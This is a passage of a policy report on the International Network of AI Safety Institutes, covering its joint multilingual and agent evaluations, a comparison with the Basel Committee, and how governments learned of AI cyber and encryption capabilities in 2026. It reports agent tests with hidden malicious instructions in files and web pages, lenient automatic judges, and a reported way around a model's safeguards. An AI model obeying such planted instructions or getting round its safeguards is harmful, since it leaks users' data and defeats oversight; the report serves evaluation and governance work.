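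Britain led the cybersecurity half, which used Mistral Large. It consisted of 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, each attempted ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for these, but reports that the members spent less time reconciling results than in the pilot because they had agreed on their prompts in advance and used one testing program, Britain's Inspect.

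The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, links to the members' multilingual report in its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The language gap also seems to have persisted beyond the models that the members tested. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), researchers put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and got no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The exact rate is uncertain because they relied on machine translation and an automatic judge, both of which the Network's members had found inadequate.

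### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this exercise as the Network's largest to date. Singapore again led one half, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools, such as email and file systems, that could do no damage outside the test.

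Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were ordinary requests with a trap in them, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password. To pass, an agent had to refuse the criminal tasks and, rather than refuse the harmless ones, carry them out safely or ask for clarification where it needed more information.

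The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model. These rates are much lower than those for chat, though the exercises used different models and tasks. With 156 tasks per language, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points. Each model attempted the tasks only once.

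The pass rate alone could mislead a government about an agent's safety, because it also depended on the agent's competence. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. Canada's team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and attributed this to the agents being worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects such agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

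Automatic marking was also less reliable for agents than it had been for chat. One judge model disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers. An institute that cannot afford human markers will therefore tend to overestimate how safe an agent is.

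France's institute found that the instructions to the judges were an avoidable source of confusion. The judges had to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, so the institute wrote a version that had them assess only how the agent had behaved.

### Which settings mattered

Britain led the other half of the agent exercise, working with Australia and the EU AI Office. They gave two open models, labelled E and F, 40 professional-level hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each task requires the agent to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw. With standard prompts, Model E solved about 10% of the hard set and 68% of the easier one, and Model F about 8% and 57%. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

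Most changes to the test setup had little effect. Changing the prompts made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of the agents' programming tools, because the agents found ways to work without it. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), produced almost no extra successes. Model E hit the lower limit on about 81% of the hard tasks it failed, but it had mostly been repeating itself, so this doesn't show that it needed a higher limit.

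Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did affect one model's scores. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set fell by about 39%. Model F's barely changed, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness. (Seah and colleagues' report swaps the two models in its list of key findings, but its detailed results consistently show the drop in Model E.) South Korea varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant effect, so temperature may distort the results of some tests but not others.

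Repeated attempts mattered more. On the easier set, Model F solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 49%. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten were hardly better than five. The fraud and leak results are therefore less certain, because they come from single runs.

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Better agents might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

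### Two institutes, the same twelve tasks

For *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for later exercises by the whole Network and had found none by October 2026. The Singapore–Korea test is smaller, but it gives the best evidence on whether two institutes can reproduce each other's results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two teams agreed on twelve tasks, such as handling a refund or welcoming a new employee, and on the criteria for marking them. Each team then built its own test environment and ran every task ten times on the same three models. A fourth model played the user and judged the results for both teams.

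The table pools the twelve tasks and shows how often an agent did everything correctly *and* handled all the data safely.

| Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19% (22 of 116) | 18% (21 of 120) |
| B | 48% (55 of 115) | 33% (40 of 120) |
| C | 21% (24 of 112) | 23% (27 of 120) |

The two institutes agree closely on Models A and C but are about 15 points apart on Model B. Singapore left out runs that hit its step limit, but counting Model B's five such runs as failures would only lower its score to 46%. Singapore found Model B the most accurate at the tasks themselves, while South Korea found Model A slightly ahead. Both found Model B the safest with data.

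The two environments differed in several ways, including the tools, the limits on a run's length and how the agent communicated with the simulated user, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which difference mattered. In the pilot, three teams had closed a similar gap by reading one another's logs, but that was a mathematics test with one right answer per question. In tests of agents, a second institute's result is useful partly because it may differ from the first, and governments should be wary of ranking models on one institute's score.

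Both institutes agreed that completing a task and protecting data are separate abilities. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C met every criterion for correctness but were never fully safe.

### Who ran the tests

The members did not share the work equally. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of each exercise and found that the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya took on a larger role over time, first marking Kiswahili answers and later writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the marking rules. Adan and colleagues argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at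 least one part of an exercise.

They acknowledge that an unrecorded role may still have existed, and that Canada and Kenya may have preferred to specialise. But the concern is a practical one for middle powers, because Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable, and the institute best placed to notice this had little control over them. If the larger institutes stopped running joint tests, Kenya would keep its tasks and its experience, but nothing in the record shows that it could run the tests alone.

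### The test they have not run

The exercises show that the members can agree on a protocol, divide the work and find one another's mistakes, but not that the Network can assess the most dangerous abilities of the newest models. None of the published exercises tested whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, or whether an agent could escape its operators' control, and none used an unreleased frontier model. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but that test involved only two members and one company.

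Extending this to ten members would require the developer's consent, which the members have no power to demand. IAPS warned in 2024 that consent may be harder to get if the results will be shared more widely. The unequal division of work could help, because only one institute would need access to run the model. The others could write tasks beforehand and mark the answers in their own languages, much as Kenya and Canada have done. The developer would still have to let that institute share the answers, and the other members would have to trust the institute that ran the tests.

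Time would be another obstacle. Five months passed between the results of the multilingual exercise and those of the agent exercise, and outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. The members would need to prepare their tasks, translations and marking rules before they received the model.

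## What can a technical network do without a political mandate?

No government has given the Network a political mandate, meaning authority to take or propose decisions on that government's behalf, so its members can only exchange technical knowledge. The history of bank supervisors helps show how far the AI institutes might get. The supervisors began meeting in a similar group in 1975, also without a treaty, and their rules eventually spread to more than a hundred countries.

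### What the members agreed to do

The ten offices set out their purpose in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), issued at the network's launch in San Francisco. It covers four areas of work.

| Area | What the members plan | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results "as appropriate" | A research agenda on AI-generated content; papers by individual members |
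| Testing | Work towards common practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing national results "as appropriate" | Three published joint exercises; guidance on automated tests |
| Guidance | Help members share approaches, such as ways of interpreting tests, "where appropriate" | No published guidance on interpreting results |
| Inclusion | Share information and tools with countries at all levels of development "where appropriate" | Free guidance and software; no new members |

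The members did not say who decides what is appropriate, so each office decides for itself. They also agreed to work "in line with our mandates", which means an office can do in the Network only what its government already allows. Because the members are offices rather than states, the head of an institute can promise staff time but not a minister's decision.

At their Seoul meeting six months earlier, national leaders had mentioned monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The institutes left this out of their mission statement, which also contains nothing about emergencies or warnings.

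The lack of guidance on interpretation matters because deciding what a test score means is political. Two institutes may agree that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether a company should sell it. The members' July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover interpretation or tests of a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way. IAPS had advised the Network in 2024 to avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable, since evidence alone cannot answer it.

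### What the Network cannot do

The Network cannot compel a company to do anything. The European Commission has legal powers over developers, but the other nine members do not gain those powers by working with it.

For the same reason, the members cannot jointly demand access to a model. IAPS suggested that companies had given the British and American institutes access to their models partly because the companies were based in those countries, whose governments could pressure them. The Network has no jurisdiction of its own, so it cannot apply such pressure itself.

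Members cannot bind one another. The United States broke no rule when it stayed out of the joint test of AI agents in July 2025. The institutes also cannot speak for their governments. If all ten judged a model to be dangerous, their statement might get a lot of attention, but it would not bind any minister.

Finally, the Network cannot order a response. Its members might find that a model can break into hospital computers, but a minister or regulator would have to decide whether to restrict the model, and the hospitals would have to repair their software. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, calls the limits of AI safety institutes "structural", because the institutes' influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation.

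### How networks of officials get results

In the early 2000s, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that much international cooperation takes place below the level of presidents and foreign ministers. *The Power and Legitimacy of Government Networks* (2004) describes groups of national officials who meet regularly to exchange information, coordinate their work and adopt policies on shared problems. Her examples include financial regulators who traced terrorist funds after the September 11 attacks, and the American and Dutch environmental agencies, which founded a worldwide network for enforcing environmental law. The AI institutes fit this description, except that most of them do not make policy.

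In a longer work from the same year, Slaughter (2004) asked how talking and exchanging information in such networks leads to concrete action. The AI institutes can do this most directly by making their test results comparable. If Singapore and Australia mark answers by the same rules and record the same settings, an Australian minister can use a Singaporean result without paying for the test again. Preregistration, which the July guidance defines in its glossary, would make results even easier to trust. The testers write down their experiments, have others review them, and approve the plan before they receive the model, which makes it harder to change the question later to fit the results.

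Methods can also spread to people outside the Network. Slaughter uses the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's term "regulatory export" for the spread of one country's rules to others. The July guidance is a good example because it draws heavily on an American draft standard. Independent testing firms in any of the ten jurisdictions can now use the method. It could also acquire some legal weight in Europe, where the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes in a footnote. A developer that had followed the Network's steps could cite them as evidence of this. The guidance is five months old, so it is too early to tell whether regulators will rely on it.

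Officials build trust by working together. When the three teams in the pilot exercise traded code and logs, each could see how carefully the others worked. Slaughter argues that people who expect to keep dealing with one another want to earn a good reputation. If Korean testers later phone London with a worrying result, their counterparts there have some reason to take it seriously before repeating the test. But this trust is partly personal and can disappear when staff leave. The first director of the American institute left less than three months after the network's launch.

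Stronger institutes can lend expertise to weaker ones through shared software, training and joint work. Slaughter adds that the prestige of membership can help officials against domestic opponents. A small institute could cite its seat in the Network when asking for a bigger budget. It is less clear how far the benefits reach. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a well-funded African institute to serve as a continental hub. Such a hub could pass on what Kenya learns, but Kenya would first need a larger role in running the tests.

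The Network also gives national leaders an existing group to assign work to, which is easier than creating a new one in the short time available at a summit. The leaders gain expertise and speed, and the group gains some of their legitimacy. In 1996 a report by the G7 finance ministers called for effective supervision in all important financial markets, and the bank supervisors' committee published 25 principles the following year. The signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 2026, likewise referred to the Network.

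### Slaughter's critics

Slaughter herself wrote that the effectiveness of government networks was "more asserted than demonstrated". Many critics worried more about the networks' legitimacy. They objected that unelected officials were making rules in private, where powerful countries could easily dominate weaker ones. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, addressed this debate from the perspective of bank regulation. Slaughter's remedies included making networks more visible and having national legislators monitor them. The AI institutes publish their methods, but outsiders can see little of what they tell one another.

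Pierre-Hugues Verdier raised a different problem in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. He argued that such networks work well when every member gains from agreeing, but struggle when an agreement would leave some members worse off or has to be enforced. Officials answer to their own governments and industries, and they usually have no authority to offer a concession on another subject in return. They therefore tend to weaken the standard or accept the one a powerful state prefers. Even then, members may gradually stop following it, because nobody can make them comply.

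The AI Network's joint tests have mostly been easy to cooperate on. All three teams in the pilot wanted to know why their mathematics scores differed, and none lost anything by finding out. Cooperation would have been harder if they had found that an American model needed months of extra work before release. An American company would have had to do that work, while people in all ten jurisdictions would have benefited. American officials would have been under pressure to dispute the finding, and the other institutes could have offered them nothing in return for accepting it.

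A defender of networks replied to Verdier on the same blog. *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) argues that treaties and international courts also fail often, so networks should not be expected to achieve perfect compliance. It adds that helping countries agree where they all gain is valuable in itself, and that specialists may spot such opportunities sooner than diplomats. But it concedes that in the financial crisis then under way, the best-established networks had been nearly silent while G20 leaders took charge.

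### What bank supervisors achieved without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the best-known of these networks. It grew out of the failure of a fairly small German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt (Herring 2017, *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*). The German authorities closed the bank at the end of the business day on 26 June 1974, when it was still mid-morning in New York. Other banks had sold Herstatt $620 million worth of European and Asian currencies and were due to receive dollars that day. The dollars did not arrive on time, and trading between the dollar and the German mark nearly stopped for several weeks. The German central bank had not consulted its counterparts abroad.

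Central bank governors from a group of rich countries then set up the Committee. Most of the supervisors had never had a chance to meet their foreign counterparts before its first meeting, in February 1975. They began by agreeing who should supervise a bank's foreign offices and that the authorities involved should exchange information. Sharing bank information across borders was illegal in several countries, which had to change their laws first.

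In 1988 the Committee went much further with its Capital Accord, which called on banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses, set at a minimum of 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The United States and Britain had pushed for the agreement and negotiated much of it before the full Committee took it up. By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had implemented the Accord, according to Quillin, although it had no enforcement mechanism and no one had campaigned systematically to spread it.

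The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee's decisions have no legal force. But the members are central banks and authorities with direct power over banks, and their representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions. Members promise to implement the Committee's standards at home by an agreed date and to let other members review how well they have done so. An agreement in Basel can therefore become a binding rule without a treaty.

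Market pressure helped too. Quillin found that regulators wanted to be seen enforcing the standard and that banks wanted to comply. Governments can also penalise banks from countries that ignore the rules. In July 2025, Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* reported that some European lawmakers had suggested doing this to American banks.

The Committee's influence has had limits. Verdier argues that banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators after the early 1990s, and that the Committee could do little about it. Its next set of rules relied more on banks' own measurements of risk, shortly before the crisis of 2007–09 showed how poor these could be. G20 leaders endorsed tougher standards in 2010, and members began reviewing one another's rules in 2012, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee.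 Even so, the United States had not implemented the final part of the package by July 2025, and British and European authorities had delayed parts of their own reforms, citing American inaction.

Supervisors who had long known each other did not always share bad news either. Herring describes a trader in the New York office of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, who made unauthorised trades for eleven years. The Japanese authorities waited about two months after learning of the losses before telling the Americans, although both countries were founding members of the Committee. Supervisors may fear that a leak will start a panic, or that a foreign authority will act on the news and leave them fewer options. An AI institute with an alarming test result could hesitate for the same reasons.

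### Which of these conditions the AI institutes meet

Political scientists have found that countries cooperate more easily when few of them need to agree, when they share a goal and expect the same results from a policy, when they have institutions for making decisions, and when experts have influence at home. Herring uses these conditions to explain why bank supervisors got further than insurance or securities regulators. The table shows where the AI institutes stand on each condition, as well as on legal power and market pressure.

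| What helped bank supervisors | AI safety institutes in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small group of countries accounted for about 90% of international banking | The ten members include the home of most leading Western developers, but not China |
| They shared a concern with financial stability | They share an interest in better tests, but differ over how much to emphasise safety |
| Every country already regulated capital and saw it as a crucial buffer against loss | They agree on how to run some tests, but have published no common limit on dangerous abilities |
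| Central bank governors had met in Basel for decades, and the BIS provided a secretariat | No secretariat; Britain coordinates |
| Few outsiders followed the subject, and many early agreements needed no new law | The tests are just as technical, but AI gets far more political attention |
| Supervisors had legal power over banks | Only the EU's representatives come from a body with such power over developers |
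| Banks wanted to comply, and foreign governments could penalise those that did not | A developer risks little by ignoring the Network's guidance, at least outside the EU |

The AI institutes clearly meet the condition of small numbers and partly meet several others. The most serious gap is their lack of legal power. A bank supervisor who agreed to the 8% rule could apply it to banks at home, whereas most of the AI institutes could only recommend a similar rule to their ministers and to companies. The Network can therefore exchange information and work out who is responsible for what, as the early Basel Committee did, but it cannot yet set a common rule, as the Committee did in the 1988 Accord.

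The history of public health suggests that this early work can still be worthwhile. Drawing on research by the economist Richard Cooper, Herring notes that countries took nearly a century to work together effectively against epidemics. They began by exchanging information and agreeing how to classify and report diseases, but could not act jointly while they disagreed about which measures worked. The AI institutes are roughly at the classification stage and probably have less than a century to learn to work together effectively.

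### IAPS's plan for a more formal network

Just before the launch, IAPS proposed giving the Network more structure. It advised the members to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' technical skills and benefited from collaboration. Besides evaluations and information sharing, it recommended building agreement on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The members instead chose automated tests as the subject of their first best-practice guidance.

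IAPS also proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes and strong cybersecurity would be core members, who could vote, see everything the Network shares and be required to help run it. Countries newer to the subject would be associates, who could join working groups and see some of the material but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could join particular projects as observers. China might come in as an associate, or individual Chinese research centres as observers, which would allow some cooperation without sharing everything.

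A small secretariat would organise the work. IAPS expected Britain and the United States to hold permanent places on it, alongside one to three other core members in rotation. Members would pay voluntarily at first, and perhaps later by a formula based on the size of their economies. IAPS did not recommend giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Leaks could help others copy dangerous abilities, and both the companies and the two leading institutes would probably prefer to keep their private arrangements.

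Two years later the Network still has the same ten members and no published tiers, and the closest it has to a secretariat is Britain's role as coordinator. Tiers could make members more willing to share sensitive results, since fewer institutes would receive them. But the countries with the weakest institutes, which depend most on others for information, would receive the least. Votes would make little difference while the Network has so little to decide. The permanent American place now looks risky because in mid-2025 the United States held the chair but had nobody to fill it.

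Working groups are the most practical part of the plan because they need no new authority. Members with the right skills could take on a project without waiting for all ten to agree, much as Singapore and South Korea did when they jointly tested AI agents in 2026.

### Would a political mandate help?

Through a mandate, governments could require their institutes to warn one another of serious findings, give the Network steady funding and settle in advance who acts on a warning. The Basel Committee's experience supports the case for a mandate. Central bank governors backed its most important early agreement, and a group of governors and heads of supervision still approves its major decisions. After 2008, G20 support gave the Committee's rules new force.

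The main argument against a mandate is that it would bring politics into the technical work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries at the United Nations, says that governments need scientific advice that takes account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence for their advice to be credible. If ministers had to act whenever the Network judged a model dangerous, they would have a strong reason to influence that judgement.

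A related objection is that AI changes too fast for a central authority to keep up. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, prefer many overlapping groups, which can adapt quickly and keep working if one fails. But they argue mainly against a single global regulator, so their argument has less force against a modest mandate for ten institutes.

The 2025 change of name is the best available evidence on whether politics would drive members out, and it is mixed. The institutes had no mandate, yet they spent part of a meeting arguing about whether to replace one word. If a name caused that much trouble, a joint decision about an American company's model would cause far more. But nobody left, and the members settled on "measurement" and "evaluation". The UK Government attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.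 The neutral wording may have made it easier for the United States to stay, though nobody can know whether it would have left otherwise.

The American government has been open about its political aims. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the American institute takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for American interests. Members of the Basel Committee, by contrast, promise to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". The AI institutes have made no such promise, and the present American administration might find it difficult to accept a mandate that required one.

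The United States was absent from the Network's 2025 agent exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting that December, and its draft standard was the main starting point for the July 2026 guidance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because of American withdrawal from joint testing. The absence in 2025 supports part of this description, but "nominal" seems too strong for the Network's work on methods, even if it may come to fit the joint tests.

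Governments could avoid much of this trouble by widening the mandates of their own institutes rather than the Network's. Since members work "in line with our mandates", each government can increase what its institute contributes without asking the other nine. It could, for instance, let the institute share certain test results with named partners without seeking fresh approval each time, and insist on the same right in agreements with developers. Bank supervisors needed similar changes in the 1970s, when several countries rewrote their secrecy laws to let them share information.

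## How did middle powers learn of dangerous AI capabilities in 2026?

Twice in 2026, American companies disclosed that their newest models could find weaknesses in technology that almost every country relies on. In April the weaknesses were in ordinary software, and in December they were in the mathematics behind internet encryption. The US government and parts of the British government received private information about both. Most other governments had to rely on public announcements.

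### A model that finds flaws in software

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. Anthropic claimed the model could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Security specialists call these flaws "zero-days" because the software's maker has had no time to fix them.

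Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The programme's web page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. All eleven are based in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Particle News' *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing* reports that the company had briefed American agencies on how the model could help attackers and defenders, even though it was in a court dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

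| Date in 2026 | Who | What they received or lost | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the April launch | US agencies | Briefings | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners, over 40 other organisations | Access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| April | UK AISI | Access; it then published test results | Anthropic, then the public |
| Spring | European Commission | Access to OpenAI's new model | OpenAI |
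| Mid-May | Finance ministries and central banks of the G20 | Promise of a briefing | Anthropic, through the Financial Stability Board |
| 30–31 May | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Offer of access to Mythos | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Access, once they met security requirements | Anthropic |
| 12 June | All foreign nationals | Loss of access to the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US government order |
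| Late June | Certain US organisations | Return of Mythos 5 | US government clearance |
| By 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic |

Governments without access still benefited from software updates. When the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw, a ministry in Nairobi gets the repair too. But these updates do not fix software that a government commissioned for itself, such as a tax system. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some were probably still unrepaired, because Anthropic also said that checking and repairing flaws had become the slow part of the work.

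### What the British institute found

In April, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports two kinds of test. This was probably the most useful independent evidence for governments without access to Mythos.

One evaluation used "capture the flag" tasks, like those in the Network's 2025 hacking tests. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded on them 73% of the time.

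A "cyber range" is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into one attack. A range called The Last Ones imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the conventional IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

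Mythos could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on a range, and its performance was still improving at that limit. In the Network's 2025 tests, doubling a much lower limit had made almost no difference to two weaker models. A government that generalised from those tests would have underestimated what an attacker with more money could get from Mythos.

The institute's test ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

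In mid-May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be luck. The margin of error runs from about 11% to 60% for three of ten and from about 31% to 83% for six of ten. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

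These posts included scores, an outline of the tests and the limits of the results, but no instructions for an attack. This is close to the selective disclosure that Canada's institute later recommended. The practical advice was to install security updates, control who has access to systems and keep thorough logs, which was simple enough for any government to follow. But to find out which of its own systems had flaws, a foreign ministry needed the model itself or help from someone who had it.

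### Finance ministries and Brussels

News of Mythos also spread through financial regulators. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. In May he asked Anthropic to brief G20 finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos had been finding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. The G20 includes Brazil, India and South Africa, which are not in the AI Network, but excludes Kenya and Singapore, which are. The article describes a plan, so it does not cover what the officials eventually heard or whether they told colleagues responsible for cybersecurity.

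The European Commission had to ask for access, and OpenAI gave it sooner than Anthropic. Shortly after Anthropic launched Mythos, OpenAI made a limited release of its own model for cybersecurity work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It offered "trusted access" to defenders whose identity it had verified, and agreed to give the Commission access too. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic had meanwhile declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

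In late May, Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and request access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

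ENISA waited about three more months. On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had already been using the model for three months. ENISA could not yet use a newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

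The cause of the delay is unclear. The security arrangements took time, and in June the US government temporarily cut off foreign users. The Commission had warned that it would secure access, if necessary, once the EU AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. ENISA got the model a few weeks after the powers took effect, but the spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and public accounts don't show that the Commission used them.

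On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme to companies and nonprofits, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, in more than 15 countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) says the recipients included governments. Anthropic's announcement did not name the countries, so other members of the Network may have been among them. But Chatham House judged the next day that most governments and central banks still lacked access.

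### A voluntary test before release

In early June, President Trump issued an executive order requesting that developers give US agencies 30 days to test new AI models before release, according to Chatham House. Companies may refuse. An earlier version allowed a longer testing period, and some technology companies reportedly lobbied against it.

As Chatham House describes it, the order offers other governments little direct benefit. American agencies run the tests, so a Japanese or Canadian ministry would see the results only if the US government or the developer chose to share them. It could still benefit indirectly if a company fixed a problem found in testing before the model went on sale.

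The Network could also use the 30 days for a joint test in which only the American institute, CAISI, ran the model. But both the developer and the US government would have to consent, and the order's request covers only the last month before release. A company may discover a dangerous ability long before then, as later happened in the encryption case.

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order, the US government went beyond asking and directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Fable is a more restricted version of Mythos for the general public. Anthropic itself employed foreign nationals and had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

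Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Britain's institute had some basis for judging this argument because it had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before Fable's launch. Most other governments could not see the evidence and had only the company's defence of its own product.

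The restrictions were temporary. In late June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Winter-Levy recounts that the government had also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and that it later lifted the restrictions on both companies. But foreign users had learned that the US government could withdraw their access in an afternoon. An institute in a middle power that was halfway through testing Fable 5 would have had to stop.

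### Weaknesses in encryption

The second case became public on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government files by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in any useful time. The companies had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

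| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who received the information |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies reported unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI |
| By 3 December | The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, learned of the discovery from its American partner | The NCSC, through classified channels |
| 2 December | US agencies issued a warning that named no algorithm | The public |
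| 3 December | The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid | The public |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries | The public |

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The best account of the timing is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. If this account is right, the US government knew of the problem at least two months before it warned the public.

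VandeHei, who does not name his sources, also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, American officials know far more about unreleased models than the voluntary order suggests, and other governments have no guarantee of being told any of it.

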